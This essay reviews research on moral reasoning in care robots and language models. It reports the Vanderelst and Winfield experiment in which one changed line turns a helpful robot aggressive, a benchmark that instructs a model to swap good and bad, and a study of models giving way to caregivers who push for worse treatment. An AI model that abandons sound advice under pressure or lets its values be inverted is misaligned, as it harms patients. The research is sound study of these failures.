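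Another contributor, the philosopher Fabio Fossa, gave probably the best answer to the example of Corti. If people need moral judgement to do a task, anyone who gives the whole task to a machine gives it the moral part as well. Corti has no moral role only because the operator still makes the moral judgements. Designers could make a robot stop whenever a moral question arises, but Fossa points out that it would then no longer work by itself, which was its attraction. That leaves three choices: ban the machine, build it without regard for the moral side of its task, or build in some way of dealing with that side. Fossa prefers the last, although he admits that it may be impossible.

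Alejandro Rosas, also a philosopher, thought the healthcare robots of 2019 needed no moral reasoning. Their designers could connect each set of facts to the right action, much as the designers of a cash machine do, and only the designers had to think about the principles behind the connections. He thought a robot meant to make patients feel cared for might be an exception, because it would have to balance their feelings against the aims of treatment. Ben Byford, who presents a podcast on machine ethics, raised the problem of situations the designers had not listed. A robot with only built-in safeguards may do nothing in such a situation, and he expects some moral reasoning would let it do something useful.

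The two sides agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Alan Winfield, who built the robot that kept another robot out of a hole, agreed with van Wynsberghe and Robbins that artificial moral agents are not inevitable, and he was sceptical about using them outside the laboratory. But he thought a moratorium was premature because nobody had started to develop them commercially. The Andersons, whose programs learn principles from cases with agreed answers, want people to keep making the decisions on which ethicists disagree, and want a machine's designers and builders to be blamed for its misconduct.

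### Keeping robots away from moral decisions

Sharkey (2017), in *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, examined what researchers had built and found that robots described as ethical worked only in narrow settings and could seldom justify what they did. In one of Winfield's experiments, two robots standing in for people headed for a hole at the same time, and the robot meant to save them sometimes dithered between them. Reporters wondered whether it was facing a dilemma, but Sharkey attributes the dithering to its programmers having given it no way to decide whom to save first.

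Sharkey links moral competence to an understanding of the social situation. Even a robot that only follows rules needs some of that understanding. She cites a rule of engagement from Kosovo that let soldiers use minimum force against someone "about to commit an act which endangers life". A machine could apply that rule only if it could tell what people intended. A care robot has similar difficulty applying a rule about a patient who is "highly distressed".

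Sharkey says researchers can keep trying to build robots capable of ethical behaviour, or people can avoid placing robots in situations that demand moral competence. She sees value in both but considers the second more responsible. It is the safer policy for tasks that consist of moral judgments, such as deciding which of an older person's activities to prevent. But a hospital cannot always tell in advance which situations will demand moral competence. Carrying a tablet to a woman's bedside seems like a transport task, but it becomes a moral one if she turns to the wall.

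### One changed line of code

Even a robot that reasoned well about people might be dangerous if someone misused it. Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, demonstrated this with two Nao robots, one of which played a person. The "person" had to walk to one of two spots on the floor without knowing which earned a reward and which earned a penalty. The other robot, her assistant, did know. It predicted her destination from the direction she was walking, and it chose among five actions: doing nothing, walking to either spot, or pointing to either spot. It predicted the outcome of each action and calculated how desirable that outcome was.

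Vanderelst and Winfield ran three experiments with the same program, changing only the line that calculated desirability:

| Version | What counts as desirable | When she heads for the right spot | When she heads for the wrong spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | Her reward | Does nothing | Waves and points to the right one |
| Competitive | Its own reward | Walks there itself and blocks her | Walks to the right one and lets her go wrong |
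| Aggressive | Her loss | Points to the wrong one, and she switches | Does nothing |

The aggressive version is the ethical one with a minus sign:

desirability (aggressive) = − desirability (ethical)

To help someone, a robot has to predict what she will do and know what is good for her, and it could use the same knowledge to harm her. If the Andersons' Nao robot were programmed to harm patients instead of helping them, it would nag a patient about her vitamins but not remind her to take her insulin.

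Vanderelst and Winfield worry about dishonest makers, about users or engineers who choose bad settings, and most of all about hackers. A maker could encrypt the ethical rules, or have the robot check them against a secure server and switch them off if the check failed. But a determined attacker might still steal the keys. They conclude that these risks raise serious doubts about building ethical decisions into robots on which people's safety depends.

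The experiments show that the change is easy to make, but they don't show that anyone is likely to make it. The "person" in them was a robot that always obeyed its assistant's pointing, and real people might stop trusting an assistant that kept costing them money. Somebody who can rewrite a hospital robot's code could also do harm without altering its ethical rules, for example by changing the address on a delivery of morphine. Vanderelst and Winfield accept that hackers can attack ordinary robots but argue that explicit ethics make an attack easier, because a few rules control everything the robot does. That is a good reason to protect those rules. The argument counts equally against any robot that predicts and influences people, including a companion robot sold purely as entertainment.

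Patients would lose out if makers followed the advice to give users no ethical settings at all. Annie, for example, could no longer choose how often the robot reminds her or whom it tells. A maker could instead let her choose within a fixed range, such as one to three reminders, and lock everything else.

### Nurses' judgement, and too few nurses

The other danger is that a robot works well enough that a hospital stops relying on its nurses' judgement. In *What Does Moral Agency Mean for Nurses*, Ulrich, Oh and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems should not replace nurses as moral agents, people who can tell right from wrong and answer for what they do. Nurses decide when to follow a protocol and when to depart from it for a particular patient. When a nurse interviews a new patient, she also responds to the patient's fears with a look or a gesture, and Ulrich and colleagues do not believe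 a machine can replace this. They want clear limits on AI in conversations about dying. They would use AI to support nurses' decisions, and they warn that nurses who rely on it too heavily may lose some of their own moral agency.

They also place responsibility for using AI well "squarely" on the nurse. This fits badly with the rest of their argument, because she could be blamed for machines she barely controls.

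Poulsen and the Andersons had argued the other side seven years earlier. There are too few carers, so the Andersons think it is ethically better to develop machines for this work than to leave it undone, provided the machines behave ethically. They give the example of someone who wants to stay at home when no trained person is available to help. Ulrich and colleagues compare a robot with a good nurse at the bedside, but without a robot, that person may have no one to care for them.

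The shortage of nurses is a strong argument for robots that fetch, lift and remind. It supports giving them moral reasoning only when a decision cannot wait and nobody answers the robot's call, as might happen with the man with low blood sugar. Even then, a doctor who knows him can decide beforehand that the robot should call an ambulance. Giving robots moral reasoning could also prolong the shortage, because a hospital that believes its robots can judge patients' refusals has less reason to hire nurses.

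### What would count as moral reasoning?

All of this would be academic if nobody could build such a robot. Whether they can depends on which ability they mean. Ulrich and colleagues take three elements of moral agency from the American association of nursing colleges: awareness of an ethical issue, a moral choice, and action on that choice. Their own definition adds accountability. Someone who dealt properly with the woman's refusal would need all four:

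| Ability | At the bedside |
|---|---|
| Noticing | Seeing that she has been crying, and that this matters more than the tablet |
| Judging | Concluding that the tablet can wait, and being able to say why |
| Acting | Leaving her in peace and telling the nurse, every time, even when a relative objects |
| Answering for it | Facing her afterwards if the decision was wrong |

Language models have made by far the most progress in judging. Two recent studies show the extent of this progress, one using film plots and the other using conversations about patients.

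### Judging scenes from science fiction

For *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) had a language model recall moments in 824 films, novels and other works when a robot or AI made an important decision. The model turned these moments into 9,056 questions and wrote good and bad alternatives to what the machine in the story did. Three people then labelled 264 answers to 51 of the questions as desirable or undesirable. The main results cover the 189 answers that all three agreed on.

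Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model that newer ones have since replaced, classified the same answers. Sermanet and colleagues tested it alone and with various written principles, which they call constitutions. They also told it to swap its understanding of good and bad, to see whether the principles would hold up:

| Written principles | Agreement with people | Agreement after the swap |
|---|---|---|
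| None | 79.4% | 23.3% |
| One line, about doing what is best for humanity | 91.0% | 44.4% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 91.0% | 70.9% |
| The Three Laws, amended once by the model | 95.8% | 45.0% |
| A Hippocratic oath | 93.7% | 64.6% |
| 128 rules drawn from science fiction, amended ten times | 91.5% | 92.3% |

The fictional machines' decisions agreed with the raters only 21.2% of the time, so the model's judgement was very good by comparison. Written principles seemed to improve it, but Sermanet and colleagues point out that the comparison was unequal. Without principles, the model had to decide whether an answer was desirable. With them, it only had to decide whether the answer broke a rule, which is usually easier. The wording of the principles made little difference before the swap. The best result beat the single line by nine answers out of 189.

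The results after the swap bear on Vanderelst and Winfield's worry, because a long, specific list of rules mostly withstood an instruction to reverse good and evil, something their robot's single line of code could not do. But the list was over 300,000 characters long, more than a hospital's ethics committee could sensibly review. A hacker who can insert an instruction may also be able to delete the list.

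Scenes such as a computer deciding whether to launch nuclear missiles are also easier to judge than most refusals of medicine. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that they made the test easier still by leaving out the answers on which the raters disagreed. The model had to give a verdict on each answer, but nobody scored its reasons. The study therefore measured whether the model reached the same conclusions as three people, which is only part of making a sound moral argument.

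### When the family asks for the wrong treatment

A model in a care robot would have to keep to its judgement while someone argued with it. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, October 2026) tested this with 450 cases based on clinical guidelines, split equally between older adults, children and animals. In each case, a language model playing a doctor or vet spent up to five turns advising another model playing a caregiver, such as the patient's adult child. The caregiver asked neutrally, asked in one of five styles, such as fearfully or claiming authority, or asked for a treatment that the guidelines showed to be worse. The facts about the patient stayed the same.

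A third model judged when the advice first became inappropriate. The last three columns give the share of cases in which this happened by the fifth turn, counting only cases in which the adviser's first answer to a neutral question had been appropriate:

| Model | Appropriate first answer | Neutral caregiver | Changed style only | Asks for the worse treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.4% | 3.9% | 6.0% | 33.9% |
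| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95.1% | 4.2% | 6.3% | 32.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90.9% | 15.8% | 20.2% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.7% | 19.3% | 22.9% | 70.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 88.0% | 27.5% | 34.4% | 37.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 74.4% | 40.8% | 46.1% | 74.9% |

Changing only the tone of a request made little difference to the models' answers. Asking for a particular treatment mattered much more, and the largest jump came after a single follow-up. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rate rose from 7.1% in the first answer to 42.0% in the second. In one conversation about a baby who was spitting up milk, it kept its medical objections to an acid-suppressing drug but offered the drug anyway, so a model can evidently give the wrong advice even when its argument is right.

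The effect may be smaller than it appears in the table. Two medical trainees reviewed 60 of the conversations. By their ratings, asking for the worse treatment raised the failure rate in the matched conversations by 20.0 and 16.7 percentage points, compared with 46.7 points by the judging model's ratings. All the conversations were simulated, and the simulated caregivers never gave up, so the figures do not measure how often such failures would happen in a clinic.

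Mishra and colleagues also varied who made the request. In 112 of the cases about older adults, either the patient or the patient's adult child requested the worse treatment. The request raised the failure rate by 35.4 points when it came from the patient and by 33.4 points when it came from the child, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But a patient with decision-making capacity may turn down the better treatment for herself, while her adult child may not turn it down for her. The study scored medical quality and not respect for patients' rights, so giving way to the patient may sometimes have been less of a fault than the scores imply, but this does not excuse giving way just as readily to the child.

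In the children's cases, Mishra and colleagues told the models to put the patient's care first while acknowledging the caregiver's wishes. When the caregiver combined one of the five styles with a request for the worse treatment, this instruction reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate from 40.1% to 32.4% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 56.7% to 42.1%. One written principle therefore helped, but not nearly enough for a hospital to rely on it.

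### Noticing and acting

In both studies, the model received a written description of the situation with the important facts already picked out. A robot at the bedside has to pick them out itself. If the woman has just learned that her husband is dead, the important clue may be a letter on her blanket. GuardianBench tests something similar for physical hazards, which don't include clues like the letter.

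Mishra and colleagues measured whether models noticed that nobody was speaking for the patient when a caregiver asked for worse treatment of an older adult. A good adviser would have asked what the patient wanted. The models asked, or suggested checking, in only 12.6% of the answers in which their advice first went wrong. Where the advice stayed appropriate, they did so in 17.5% of the final answers. The models could probably have explained why a patient's wishes matter if someone had asked them.

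There is also some evidence about how models act. Sun and colleagues' language models refused harmful orders more often when they controlled a robot's joints than when they controlled the position of its grippers, although how a model moves an arm should not affect whether an order is wrong. But that study and Nakao and Takemoto's tested only whether models refuse bad orders, and a robot that deals with the woman's tablet must also do the right thing when no one has ordered anything bad.

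The phrase "cannot yet reason morally" is too strong if it means that no machine can reach a sensible verdict on a written case. It still fairly describes a robot that has to notice the moral problem in a real situation and keep to its answer when a worried son objects.

### Who could answer for it?

Researchers can score a robot's moral judgments and actions, but they cannot determine by testing whether the robot is accountable for them. *Human preferences for cognitive and emotional capabilities in robots* (Nääs, Thellman and Ziemke, 2025) surveyed 271 people in Sweden, most of them students, and 84 added usable comments about the mental abilities they wanted in robots. Sixteen of the 84 raised doubts about robots and morality, mostly because people disagree about what is right. One wrote that "individuals" who cannot be held accountable should not make moral decisions.

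Most of the philosophers Ulrich and colleagues discuss would agree that current systems cannot be held accountable as people are. Carissa Véliz calls algorithms "moral zombies" because they feel nothing and so cannot answer for what they do. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* reaches a similar conclusion by defining moral agency to include understanding norms and being accountable. On this account, a robot exercises only the authority people have delegated to it, and its designers and the people who delegated the task remain responsible.

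Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders dissent, arguing that a rescue dog can be a moral agent because it does good or bad things, even though it is not morally responsible for them. Ulrich and colleagues object that this seems to remove accountability by definition. *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* goes further, challenging the common view that robots cannot be responsible in the way that adults are. Daniel Tigard suggests treating machines as if they were responsible in some situations, while still demanding that their programmers or users take responsibility, even for behaviour they could not have foreseen.

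Tigard's proposal is the most useful of these to a patient, as long as its second half is carried out. A patient whom a robot has pressured into taking the wrong tablet may want an explanation, an assurance that it will not happen to anyone else, and compensation. A robot with a language model can produce an explanation, but even a fluent one may not describe what caused its behaviour. The maker or the hospital has to provide the assurance and the compensation. A nurse who ignored a patient could lose her licence, which gives her a reason to think before she acts, whereas switching off a robot punishes at most the hospital that paid for it.
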